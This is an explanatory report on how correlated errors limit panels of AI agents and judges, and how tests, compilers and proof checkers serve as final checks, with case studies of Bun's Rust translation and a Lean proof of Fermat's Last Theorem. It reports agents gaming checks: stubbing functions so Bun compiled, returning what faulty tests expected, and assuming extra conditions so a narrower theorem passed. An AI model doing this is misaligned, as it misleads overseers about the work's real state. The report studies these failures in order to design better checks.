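Beyond three agents, each additional one makes a unanimous verdict less trustworthy. The accuracy of a majority vote still rises as the group grows, but it can't exceed 95%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind for models whose errors have a common cause. In the ten-agent example, a vote of eight to two is much better evidence than a unanimous one because it rules out the shared mistake, which would have affected all ten agents. The majority in such a vote is therefore right 99.98% of the time.

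The effective number of votes does not show this. The correlation in the example is only about 0.17, so the ten agents count as four independent ones. If four independent agents with the same overall accuracy all agreed, they would be right 99% of the time.

Real claims vary in difficulty, which makes unanimous verdicts more reliable on average than in this example. If half of the claims are so easy that no agent gets them wrong, unanimous verdicts are right 96% of the time overall, but still 67% of the time on the harder half.

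Too little disagreement can be a warning sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. If a real panel disagrees much less than its accuracy implies, the questions may vary in difficulty or the advisers may share errors. Telling these apart requires a set of questions with known answers.

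### Programs written by people who never conferred

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write the same program, all versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The calculations behind the method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before all of them ran on the same million random inputs.

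The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed so far appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, some students checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

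Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs. But if all the failures fall within a difficult 2% of inputs, and each program fails on a random half of those, both fail on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

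Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small application and concluded, fairly cautiously, that redundancy may be less reliable than the theory predicts, without calling it useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They kept the same specification and used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages.

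| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27, by students | 48, by coding agents |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification required each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

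Voting still helped by removing the mistakes of individual programs, but it left their common mistake largely in place. A single program failed 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program with 10,469 failures, which the other two programs in a trio could outvote. Nearly a third of the trios still failed some inputs, and those trios failed about 416 on average. These failures all lie within the 429 shared ones, because a trio fails only when at least two of its members do.

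### How often language models fail together

AI judges are unlikely to err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) mentions shared training text, similar architectures and reused prompt templates as reasons.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection of 71 models and 42% of the time in another of 349. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

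Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models would be expected to share them more often than if they chose at random. A tempting answer still misleads a panel, whatever makes it tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

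*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

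All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 29 of these verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than the rest, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the other pairs. In the ten-agent example, a split vote can be more reliable than a unanimous one. The result here differs, presumably because real questions vary so much in difficulty.

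Part of the correlation may come from the answer key, which was the majority opinion of 100 people on sentences that are often ambiguous. If the models all read "contradicts" more broadly than people do, their resulting disagreements with the key count as shared errors. But the panel also counted as only about two judges in a test where it chose the better of two responses and the answers were clearer. The panel was right 92.7% of the time in that test, and its best member 95.5%. Comparing the panel with its best member is somewhat unfair, though, because a user needs an answer key to identify that member. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving more accurate judges more weight, but the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

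### Different model families

The most common remedy is to use models from several companies, which does help with code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. In Agarwal's field study, the critic from another model family found three bugs in libfuse that reviewers from the first family had missed.

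Mixing companies helped much less in Kohli's panel. The error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three pairs with the highest correlations were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Company names can also be a poor guide to how different two models are. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

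Even a real drop in correlation may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact chance that two verifiers both accept a false claim. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are their chances of accepting it separately, the chance that both do is:

```
f₁ f₂ + r √( f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂) )
```

Suppose each of two verifiers accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would pass both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 9.8% pass both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using verifiers that each accept only 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%.

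This example uses the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families. They tested 15 models, using a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9%. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. A workflow should therefore choose a verifier mainly for its accuracy, and prefer one from another family when the candidates are about equally good.

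### Different information and different methods

Changing the model doesn't prevent mistakes that come from the material. Models from five companies may all rely on the outdated comment in `orders.py` or misread an ambiguous sentence in the script's instructions. Giving each agent different material could help more. One could read the callers, another the web server's configuration, and a third only the code with the comments removed.

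*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives a small example of this remedy. One model classified the speakers in recordings of city council meetings three times, with different input each time. The three versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, so varying the input achieved only a small part of the possible gain. All three versions used the same model, and their inputs may have overlapped.

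A different method of judging doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any reasoning. The ordinary judges repeated 96.0% of one decision model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about half. More expensive judges from the same companies also repeated these errors. Some of the errors may reflect a different standard rather than mistakes, since most judges rated the work lower than the human raters did. The two methods also have more in common than they appear to, since at least one of the decision models is a retrained language model and both kinds of judge read the same text.

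The probes used by Gorbett and colleagues are also a different method, and pairs of them jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' ordinary answers. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the ordinary answers. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, which they gained from training on data that people had labelled.

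### Different prompts

Rewording the question seems to do very little to make agents more independent. When Kohli rephrased the prompt, reversed the order of the options or increased the randomness of the answers, the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Asking them to reason step by step made them slightly more alike, and the number fell to 1.9. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that the choice of prompt or programming language mattered much less than the choice of model.

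Prompts that assign agents different work are more promising than rewordings of one question, which lead them all to check the same lines of a proof. The twelve proof-checking prompts that Naik and colleagues tested, for example, direct agents to different lines.

A script can also give a verifier a claim and its opposite in separate prompts. A verifier that accepts both "line 88 is protected" and "line 88 is not protected" must be wrong about one of them, and the script can detect this without identifying which. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to measure shared errors without an answer key. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, 30 to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted were part of such a contradiction, depending on the data. The method can't detect a consistent mistake, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

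### The case for panels of reviewing agents

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that teams should stop requiring a person to review routine code changes. Human reviewers often miss deep faults and tend to approve long, plausible changes from an AI agent without much scrutiny. As agents write more code, the queue for human review grows. Agents can read whole files, run the tests and review every change at once. People would keep control of risky changes, new architecture and regulated code.

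To address the objection that a model may silently approve a faulty change, Monperrus proposes running several independent agents, perhaps with different models and prompts, and accepting a change only if all approve.

This rule can be very useful even if the agents share some mistakes. Suppose all reviewers miss the same 5% of faulty changes, and each independently misses 20% of the rest. One reviewer then approves 24% of faulty changes, three together approve 5.8%, and ten approve 5.0%. Three reviewers provide nearly all of the benefit. Adding more can't lower the rate below 5%, and each extra reviewer adds another chance to reject a good change.

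Monperrus also discusses the objection that if the same model family writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook exactly the kind of vulnerability that the writer tends to produce. The essay's answer is to use the newest models specialised in security, which do well on tests of finding vulnerabilities. A more accurate reviewer should miss fewer flaws, but a high score doesn't show whether the flaws it still misses are the ones the writer tends to introduce. Monperrus doesn't measure this overlap, and the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it may grow as models improve. In Agarwal's field study, agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL and unanimously rejected a real one in lcms2.

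People share mistakes too, as the 1986 experiment found, so neither people nor agents should be expected to be independent reviewers. A human reviewer is useful if their mistakes differ from the agents'. Kohli estimated that ten people judging the same sentences would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable and may not apply to code.

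If it does, a person who finds few faults could still be worth adding. In the example above, ten agents approve 5% of faulty changes. An eleventh agent with the same blind spot would leave this at 5%, while a person who catches 30% of the faults they all miss would reduce it to 3.5%. Catching them requires careful reading, which Monperrus doubts people can sustain for every change. A team could instead have someone examine a random sample of the changes that all the agents approved. The faults found would also help it estimate how often the agents are wrong together, which it can't learn from their votes alone.

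## Tests, compilers and proof checkers as the final check

Running the program might reveal a mistake that another vote would miss because every agent makes it. In Agarwal's field study, three test cases disproved a reported flaw in OpenSSL that ten reviewers had unanimously endorsed. If a workflow repeats until an external check passes, it stops because of a fact about the work rather than the agents' opinion of it. The more of the user's goal the check covers, the more useful that fact is.

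### What a passed check establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results in the cases tested | Every other case |
| Compiler | The code follows the rules of the language, which in Rust include many rules about memory | Whether the program does what it should |
| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what its author intended |

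As with refuters, a loop that runs until a check passes gives wrong answers many chances to slip through. Let *p* now be the share of attempts that are right, with *f* again the chance that a wrong one passes. If every right attempt passes and the attempts are independent, the chance that the loop ends on a wrong answer is:

```
   (1 − p) f
---------------
 p + (1 − p) f
```

| Attempts that are right | *f* = 30% (a weak refuter) | *f* = 2% (a good test suite) | *f* = 0.1% |
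|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 85% | 28% | 2% |

If agents solve a task in only 5% of attempts and retry until the tests pass, more than a quarter of these loops end with a wrong program, even if the test suite lets through only one wrong program in 50.

In practice, attempts aren't independent, because agents read the error messages and try to pass the check. This usually helps them find the right answer, but it can also lead them to satisfy the check without doing the work, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did when they returned whatever a faulty test expected. A model that writes its own tests may also repeat its mistakes in them. If it thinks prices should be in euros when the user wanted cents, it may write both the code and the tests in euros, and every test will pass. A check that existed before the workflow began avoids this problem.

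### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun's translation to Rust, with which Anthropic launched dynamic workflows, had such a check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the fullest account of the project. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. The main source is therefore an employee of the company that sells the model and the tool.

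Bun consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Zig programmers release memory by hand, and Bun's developers kept finding places where the program never released memory, released it twice, or used it after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects most code of this kind, so moving to Rust would give Bun an external check it had lacked. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run on both the Zig and Rust versions.

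Sumner ran about 50 dynamic workflows over 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. In the usual loop, one agent did a piece of work, two refuters with fresh contexts looked for reasons it was wrong, and another agent applied their corrections. The rule that ended the loop changed from stage to stage.

| Stage | Work | What had to be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
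| Preparation | A guide for translating Zig patterns, and a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory | Refuters and Sumner had reviewed both documents |
| Translation | A Rust version of each of the 1,448 files | Every file had gone through two refuters and a round of fixes |
| Compilation | Repair of about 16,000 compiler errors | The compiler reported no errors |
| First commands | Repair of crashes in commands such as `bun test` | The commands ran |
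| Testing | Repair of failing tests | Every test passed on six platforms |

The first two stages relied entirely on opinion. To limit the risk, Sumner spent three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. The translation stage produced code that didn't work yet, at a peak rate of about 1,300 lines a minute.

In the later stages, the workflow used compiler errors both as its list of work and to decide when to stop. It ran the compiler once for each part of the program, saved the errors to a file and divided them among 64 agents. No agent had to judge whether the code was nearly finished, because the number of remaining errors measured progress.

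The refuters still found problems that the compiler missed. In one case, the Rust code passed memory to libuv, a library that closes connections after a short delay. Rust freed that memory as soon as the surrounding block of code ended, so libuv would have used the memory after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled because the compiler can't check what an outside library does with memory. A refuter that saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, found the problem before the merge.

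### Git collisions and stubbed functions

About two minutes into the main translation run, the agents began destroying one another's work because they shared one folder. One ran a git command that sets aside all unsaved changes, another ran the command that restores them, and a third discarded everything since the last saved version. Each command is harmless for a programmer working alone. Giving each agent its own worktree would have prevented the collisions, but Bun's repository is so big that the disk would have filled up.

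Sumner had Claude change the workflow's instructions so that agents could use git only to save a specific file and couldn't run the compiler or any other slow command. The work resumed, but too slowly, so Sumner divided it among four worktrees with 16 agents in each. Later, some tests filled the disk or started thousands of processes. An instruction no longer seemed enough, so the workflow used the operating system to limit each test's memory and processor use, though the machine still crashed several times.

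The compilation stage had a subtler problem. Agents were told to get every part of the program to compile, and some did this by replacing functions that had errors with stubs. A stub has the right name and accepts the right inputs but doesn't do the function's work. Because a program full of stubs can still compile, the number of errors fell while Bun lost functionality.

The agents had also started writing long comments defending their workarounds, so Sumner told the refuters to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, on the principle that "the code is wrong — fix the code". Sumner says the stubs and comments stopped within a few hours.

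A refuter reading the change could tell a working function from an empty one, which the compiler couldn't do. A workflow with an external check therefore still needs refuters, partly to make sure agents pass the check in the intended way. But the rule depended on a person noticing the pattern. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows and, when something went wrong, changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

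### A passing suite and 19 regressions

When the full suite first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number had fallen to 23, and after another day and a half the suite passed completely on Linux. Several platforms passed every test and then failed some in later builds, so a single passing run on one platform would have been a poor reason to stop. The workflow continued until one build passed on all six platforms.

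On Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions, each comparing one result with the expected one. It had about 1.3 million assertions on macOS and 1.0 million on Windows. Sumner checked that the tests were running, reported that nobody had skipped or deleted any, and merged the new version on 14 May. The merge added just over a million lines. The work up to that point cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

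By early July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved the development server, which updates a web page while a programmer edits it. In simplified form, the two versions were:

```
Zig:    assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
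Rust:   debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

An assertion stops the program if something that should be true is false. This one also called `insertStale`, which adds a file to the list that the server uses for updates. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` evaluates its argument only in debug builds, which developers use for testing. In release builds, which users receive, the compiler removes the whole line, including the call to `insert_stale`. The server therefore never added the file, and live updates broke for some projects that use React, a library for building web pages.

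Sumner says that debug builds worked but doesn't explain how the error got past the refuters and the tests. The refuters in the translation stage had to check that the Rust code matched the Zig code, and the two lines match almost word for word. To catch the error, a refuter had to know how `debug_assert!` behaves in release builds and notice that the call inside it changes data. Both refuters ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the line, so if that agent overlooked the difference, they were more likely to overlook it too.

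A test run on a debug build would miss the error because the call was still there. On a release build, a test would fail only if it recreated the particular combination of React, page setup and file change that caused the problem, so even a million assertions about other situations wouldn't help. An automatic rule against assertions that change data would probably have caught the error, because it would check every line without needing a test for each situation.

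Another regression came from an unfinished part of the translation. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the Zig version had room for 2,048 names in each block. The Rust version had room for 64, which a code comment described as a placeholder until a later phase. This lowered the maximum from 8.4 million file names to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Neither the refuters nor the tests caught this placeholder, presumably because no test used that many names.

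A test can also fail when the program has improved. One test passed only if Bun reported an error when reading a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version would otherwise have run out of memory for nested calls. The Rust version needs less of this memory and could read the file, so the test failed. An agent told only to make every test pass might have made the program worse.

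### The critics, and Bun since the merge

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be enough to catch them in a million lines of "unreviewed slop". Sumner's own figures support part of this objection. Bun 1.4 fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version, so a program could pass the suite and still have at least that many bugs.

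The objection doesn't settle whether the translation was a bad idea, because the test suite was meant to check that the new version behaved like the old one, not to find every bug. An old bug that survives the translation is consistent with that goal, but the 19 regressions are failures to meet it. Nobody knows how many regressions a team of people would have introduced translating the same code by hand. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, since two refuters read every line and Sumner read many of them beside the original, though no person read them all.

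Kelley also disputes the claim that Bun's developers had been fuzzing the Zig version (feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash). Kelley says they told the Zig team that they weren't fuzzing anything. Bun had been a regular donor to Zig, and relations between the two projects had broken down long before the translation, so Kelley is not a neutral critic. But Kelley, who had doubted that the technology was ready, concedes that the translation succeeded.

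Other commentators were more impressed but also stressed the test suite. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (Gergely, Pragmatic Engineer newsletter) gives three conditions for repeating the project: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Paul Dix, who thinks people undervalue the result when they attribute it to having an old version to compare against. Dix argues that AI can produce equally complex software wherever someone can build a system to verify it. For new software, though, building that system may be most of the work, because there is no old version to define the right behaviour.

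Since the merge, Bun's developers have completed 11 rounds of AI security review, and they now fuzz all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, around the clock. By July, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing tries cases that nobody thought to include in a fixed test suite, but it mainly finds crashes, so it wouldn't detect a live update that quietly fails to arrive.

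The Rust version of Bun has been part of Claude Code since 17 June 2026. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy. Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, was out by late August, and its release notes list fixes for more than 2,900 issues.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

A proof checker covers far more than a test suite because a proof applies to every case at once. In Lean, the most widely used proof language in this work, an author writes each step of an argument as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. The kernel accepts a wrong proof only if the kernel itself has a bug.

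In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer had found a serious gap in an earlier version. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a formalisation project that was expected to take years. Dozens of Claude agents completed the formalisation in 11 days in August, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The result contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean code.

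The agents' first attempts failed. They made some early progress but lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me stores all theorem statements in a graph that records how they depend on each other. An agent can choose any unproved statement and prove it by assuming that the statements it depends on are true, leaving those for other agents to prove. The plan is therefore stored outside every agent's context window, much as in a workflow script, but here agents can extend it as they work.

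According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics. They wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents wrote all the other statements and usually checked each other's before any agent tried to prove them.

Unlike the reviews in the Bun project, these were meant to prevent wasted work. A false lemma can't damage the final proof, because the kernel would reject any attempt to prove it, but it can waste days of work. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Another agent then worked through a case that the first had only argued about in general terms, and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved another false statement because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation.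 Without a proof checker, either one could have ended up in the final result.

The platform marked the theorem "Proved" at 10 p.m. on 17 August, but the agents treated this as provisional because Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, assuming that the statements its proof relies on hold. If theorem A's proof relied on theorem B and B's proof relied on A, both could pass without either being established. The final recheck therefore recompiled every proof from its source, confirmed that each one proved the statement recorded for it, and checked that there were no circular dependencies. Two independent programs also checked the result, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

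Buzzard reviewed the proof and agreed that it establishes the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he adds that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The agents had a known proof to follow, so the project shows how well they can check an argument in detail rather than how well they can find one.

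Such checking could matter most for proofs that are too long for one person to verify. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, fills about 15,000 pages. Mathematicians declared it complete in the early 1980s, but one part, the quasithin case, had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. Human reviewers can miss such a gap for years, but a proof checker would reject the proof until someone filled the gap.

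### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches its author's intended meaning. This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A program also confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The agents may have defined some of the far more difficult objects in the proof, such as modular forms, in unusual ways, but that wouldn't affect the theorem, because its statement doesn't mention them.

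Most research results depend on definitions that are themselves hard to get right. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, had agents formalise a theorem about matrix-product states, which physicists use to describe chains of quantum particles. Each possible state *i* of a particle has a matrix *A*ⁱ. To find the coefficient for a whole chain, physicists multiply the matrices of its particles and take the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Different matrices can describe the same chain. For example, suppose that for some invertible matrix *X*:

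```
Bⁱ = X Aⁱ X⁻¹     for every i
```

In a product of several *B* matrices, each *X*⁻¹ cancels the *X* next to it. The remaining *X* and *X*⁻¹ at the two ends don't change the trace, so *A* and *B* give the same coefficients. The theorem is the converse, which is harder to prove. It states that such an *X* must exist if two sets of matrices in a certain standard form give the same coefficients for chains of every length.

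The work was divided among six kinds of agents:

- An orchestrator assigned tasks and combined the results.
- A scout searched Mathlib for useful existing theorems.
- A proof writer, running on the most capable models, wrote the Lean proofs.
- A simplifier shortened proofs and removed failed attempts.
- A synchroniser kept the Lean code in step with the blueprint, a 150-page description of the argument in ordinary mathematical language.
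- A reviewer compared the Lean statements with the blueprint and with the original papers.

In the most common arrangement, a cheap scout agent looked for a feasible route, and the expensive proof writer began only once there was one. A reviewer raised problems and another agent fixed them, until the reviewer accepted the work or five rounds had passed. The theorem cost an estimated $5,548 in model use, and the whole library about $20,000.

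People reviewed the blueprint six times, with help from separate review agents, and found 10 to 30 problems each time. The most damaging one arose early. Physicists can rescale the matrices to satisfy either of two convenient conditions, but in general not both. The agents assumed both, which made the theorem much easier to prove. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem covered only a small part of the intended cases, and many later lemmas relied on the same assumption. After a person pointed this out, the agents reorganised the argument without further guidance.

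In another case, the agents compared how the states behave as the chain grows without limit, although the theorem is about exact equality at every finite length. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac also warn that a theorem may hold only because nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such numbers.

These mistakes resemble the stubs in Bun. In both projects, agents under pressure to pass a check did an easier task that also satisfied it. A stub usually fails as soon as a test needs the function, but a theorem that is too narrow may cause no trouble until someone tries to apply it.

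One safeguard is to require a comparison of the formal statement with the original claim. *Colombo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that certifies a result only if Lean accepts the proof and a separate review finds that the formal statement matches the claim, including its assumptions and range. The review still relies on judgement, so the agents can all get it wrong. But it covers much less material, because a reader who trusts Lean has to examine only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, not what may be millions of lines of proof.

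### VERDICT

Agents can also define convergence so that reaching it implies the work is correct, at least relative to a specification. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for C programs. Agents propose proofs that a program can't cause runtime errors, such as dividing by zero or using memory that doesn't belong to it. Frama-C, an established verification tool, checks the proofs.

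A separate agent writes the contract for each function in the program. The contract consists of preconditions, which must hold when another function calls this one, and postconditions, which the function guarantees in return. Suppose `reverse` reverses a list of numbers by repeatedly calling `swap`, which exchanges two of them. The contract for `swap` requires both positions to lie within valid memory. Anyone verifying `reverse` then only has to show that it always calls `swap` with valid positions, and can ignore how `swap` works.

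Older methods verify `swap` before `reverse`, so much of the work has to wait. In VERDICT, all the agents can start at once. The agent for `reverse` bases its proof on a guessed contract for `swap`. When the real contract arrives, the agent checks whether its proof still holds. If not, it can repair the proof, ask the agent for `swap` to change the contract, or add a precondition to `reverse`. For example, if `reverse` requires only that *n* isn't negative, its agent can't show that the positions are valid. It might add the requirement that the list contains *n* numbers, which every function that calls `reverse` then has to meet. Changes can therefore pass back and forth between functions and their callers several times.

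An agent has converged when three conditions hold at the end of the run:

1. It has finished its current work.
2. Frama-C has proved everything the agent is responsible for.
3. No message about a changed contract or a new request is waiting for it.

If all the agents have converged, every function meets its own contract, every call satisfies the contract of the function it calls, and no proof relies on an outdated contract. It follows, regardless of the agents' opinions, that the program has no runtime errors if whoever starts it meets the preconditions of its entry functions (those that no other function in the program calls).

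Lin and colleagues also distinguish convergence from stopping. In most of their tests, each agent had up to 24 rounds. Once all the agents have used up their rounds, the run ends and discards any remaining messages, but those agents don't count as converged. A user can see which parts of the program have a complete proof. Anthropic's phrase "until the answers converge" leaves this unclear.

The largest test was a program of about 20,000 lines that reads X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. The table gives average results with Claude Opus 4.5.

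| System | Runtime-error goals proved | Contract goals proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 5.7 hours |
| PREGUSS | 58.3% | 59.6% | 70 hours |
| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 18 hours |

Human experts had needed months to verify the same program. VERDICT was fast, but its model use cost 2.7 times as much as PREGUSS's. On small programs with few layers of calls, the three systems were much closer in quality.

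The 100% in the table is slightly weaker than it looks because about 9% of the contract goals remained unproved. Some agents had presumably not converged, so the guarantee doesn't cover the whole program, but it still applies to any part in which every agent converged.

The agents' own measure did track the outside one in two smaller pieces of the same program. Fewer than half of the agents had converged after one round. The share that had converged stopped rising after about eight rounds, as did the share of contract goals that a separate run of Frama-C could prove. Without requests between agents, the share of goals proved on these pieces fell from 99.7% to 81%.

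Even with full convergence, the proof would probably fall short of what a user wants. It covers only runtime errors, so a certificate reader that accepted every forged certificate could pass as long as it never crashed.

The other gap is in the preconditions of the entry functions. An agent that can't prove its function safe may add a precondition, which the callers then have to meet or pass on. Entry functions have no callers within the program, so no other proof has to meet their preconditions. If an entry function ended up requiring an empty certificate, every proof could succeed, but the guarantee would be almost useless because it would cover only empty certificates. The extra assumption in the tensor-network proof posed the same danger, but this one is easier to check for because a person needs to read only the entry functions' preconditions.

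## Workflows compared with one agent on the same budget

A workflow may beat a single agent only because it has a bigger budget. With the same money, a user could let one agent work longer, or run it many times and combine the answers. In comparisons on similar budgets, one agent has usually matched or beaten a team of agents on problems that fit in its context window. Teams have done better mainly on work that splits into separate pieces.

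### What has to be equal

Whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. In Choi and colleagues' test, two rounds of debate on average beat a single attempt but lost to a plain vote, which uses less compute.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison could hold equal: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of separate answers, and tool use. Matching one often leaves another unequal. In the earlier example, 16 sub-agents read 200 files in 26 minutes, while one agent would need almost seven hours. Both might use the same number of tokens, but a user with a deadline would still prefer the workflow.

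The team and the single agent don't always have to spend exactly the same amount. Researchers can show that the team's coordination helps if the team beats an agent that spent at least as much, or that it doesn't help if an agent does as well without spending more.

A debate costs more than the number of agents suggests because agents also read one another's answers. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single attempt. The debate then costs as much as this many separate attempts:

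```
KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r
```

For five agents and three rounds, this is 15 + 40*r*. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with a small Llama model, such a debate used about as much compute as 22 attempts and answered 56.7% of questions correctly. A vote among 16 separate attempts used less compute and scored 58.1%, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

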